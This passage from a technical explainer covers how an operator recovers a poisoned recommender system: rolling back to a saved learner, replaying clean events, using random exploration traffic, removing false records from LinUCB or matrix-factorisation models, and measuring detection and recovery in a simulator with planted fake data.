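If the attack is still causing harm, the quickest response is to load a copy of the learner from before the attack and stop it updating while staff investigate. The copy has to predate the first false record, which may be weeks older than the first alert. On Amazon, the median deleted review had been up for 53 days. An operator that takes that long to find false records would need to keep about two months of events and saved copies of the learner.

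Replaying the clean events in their original order then restores what the saved copy lacks. This matters most for items added after the save, which would otherwise have no history.

A replay can't supply responses that nobody gave. While A was hidden, the log recorded half a million responses to B and almost none to A. The operator can still estimate B's click rate from those responses but can't tell how the same readers would have reacted to A.

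A small amount of random traffic would have filled much of this gap. If the page had chosen a headline at random for 1% of readers, the log would contain about 2,500 genuine showings of A from the attack period. An estimate based on those showings would typically be within 0.006 of A's true click rate. The operator should also record the probability of each choice, so that it can give extra weight to rewards from rarely shown items. The resulting estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot when the probabilities are small.

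Without such traffic, the operator has to show suppressed items again and collect new responses. It could show A to 10,000 randomly chosen readers, which would typically measure its click rate to within 0.003. If A's true rate were only 0.06, the trial would lose 200 clicks compared with showing B, far fewer than the 10,000 lost in the attack. A restaurant should be tested in the same positions on the page as its rivals, since a listing at the bottom would attract few clicks however good the restaurant was.

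### Removing data from a trained recommender

How hard it is to remove a false record depends on what the recommender stores. For a simple average, the operator subtracts the false clicks and showings from the totals. A linear learner such as LinUCB is almost as easy. It calculates its weights as

weights = (λI + sum of xxᵀ)⁻¹ × (sum of rx)

where x is the list of features for one showing, r is its reward, and λI is a fixed term that keeps the weights small. Each record adds one term to each sum. Subtracting those terms gives exactly the weights that the learner would have calculated from the remaining records.

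Matrix factorisation has no such shortcut, because the software fits all its numbers together. The false five-star ratings for the steakhouse changed the numbers that describe the steakhouse, which changed the numbers that describe the customers who had rated it, and so on through the table. The safest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch on clean data.

Some designs reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing customers into groups, training a separate model on each and averaging the predictions. The operator then retrains only the models that were trained on false records. With ten groups and five fake accounts spread at random, it would have to retrain about four models. With 50 fake accounts, it would almost certainly have to retrain all ten, so the design saves little computation after a large attack. Separating customers with similar tastes may also make ordinary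 recommendations worse.

Other methods estimate how much each false record changed the model and adjust the model's parameters to compensate. These methods are faster than full retraining but approximate. Before relying on one, the operator should compare its results with those of a fully retrained model, both for the promoted item and for overall accuracy.

### A test with planted data

An operator can test all of this on a simulator of its own platform, separate from the live service. The simulator needs a copy of the learner, the usual detectors and artificial customers whose behaviour matches past logs. The operator runs it once without an attack, then again with the same customers and added false records. Each false record has a label that the detection team shouldn't see until the run is over.

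The comparison gives three measurements:

- time to detection: the time from the first false record to the first correct alert;
- lost reward: total genuine reward in the clean run minus total genuine reward in the attacked run;
- time to recovery: the time from the first false record until a buried item regains at least nine-tenths of its share of showings in the clean run and keeps it.

For a promoted item, recovery means that its share falls back close to its level in the clean run.

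Suppose the two-headline page has 10,000 readers a day, and false visits keep A hidden from launch onward. The alert comes after 12 days and the repair takes two more. By then, 140,000 readers have seen B, and the page has lost 2,800 clicks. Without the attack, UCB would still have lost about 440 clicks while it tried both headlines, so the attack's lost reward is about 2,360 clicks. Each extra day would add about 180, a figure the operator can use to judge the value of a faster alert.

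The test should include attacks of several sizes at several times, because timing can decide whether an attack works. It should also include sudden changes that no attacker caused, such as those from a celebrity's recommendation, a logging fault or a fan campaign. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging every change. Staff should carry out the repair themselves, including finding the saved learner and getting permission to load it. If detection takes 20 days in the simulator, a queue that holds seven days of events is too short for a replay, and the operator should extend it before a real attack.
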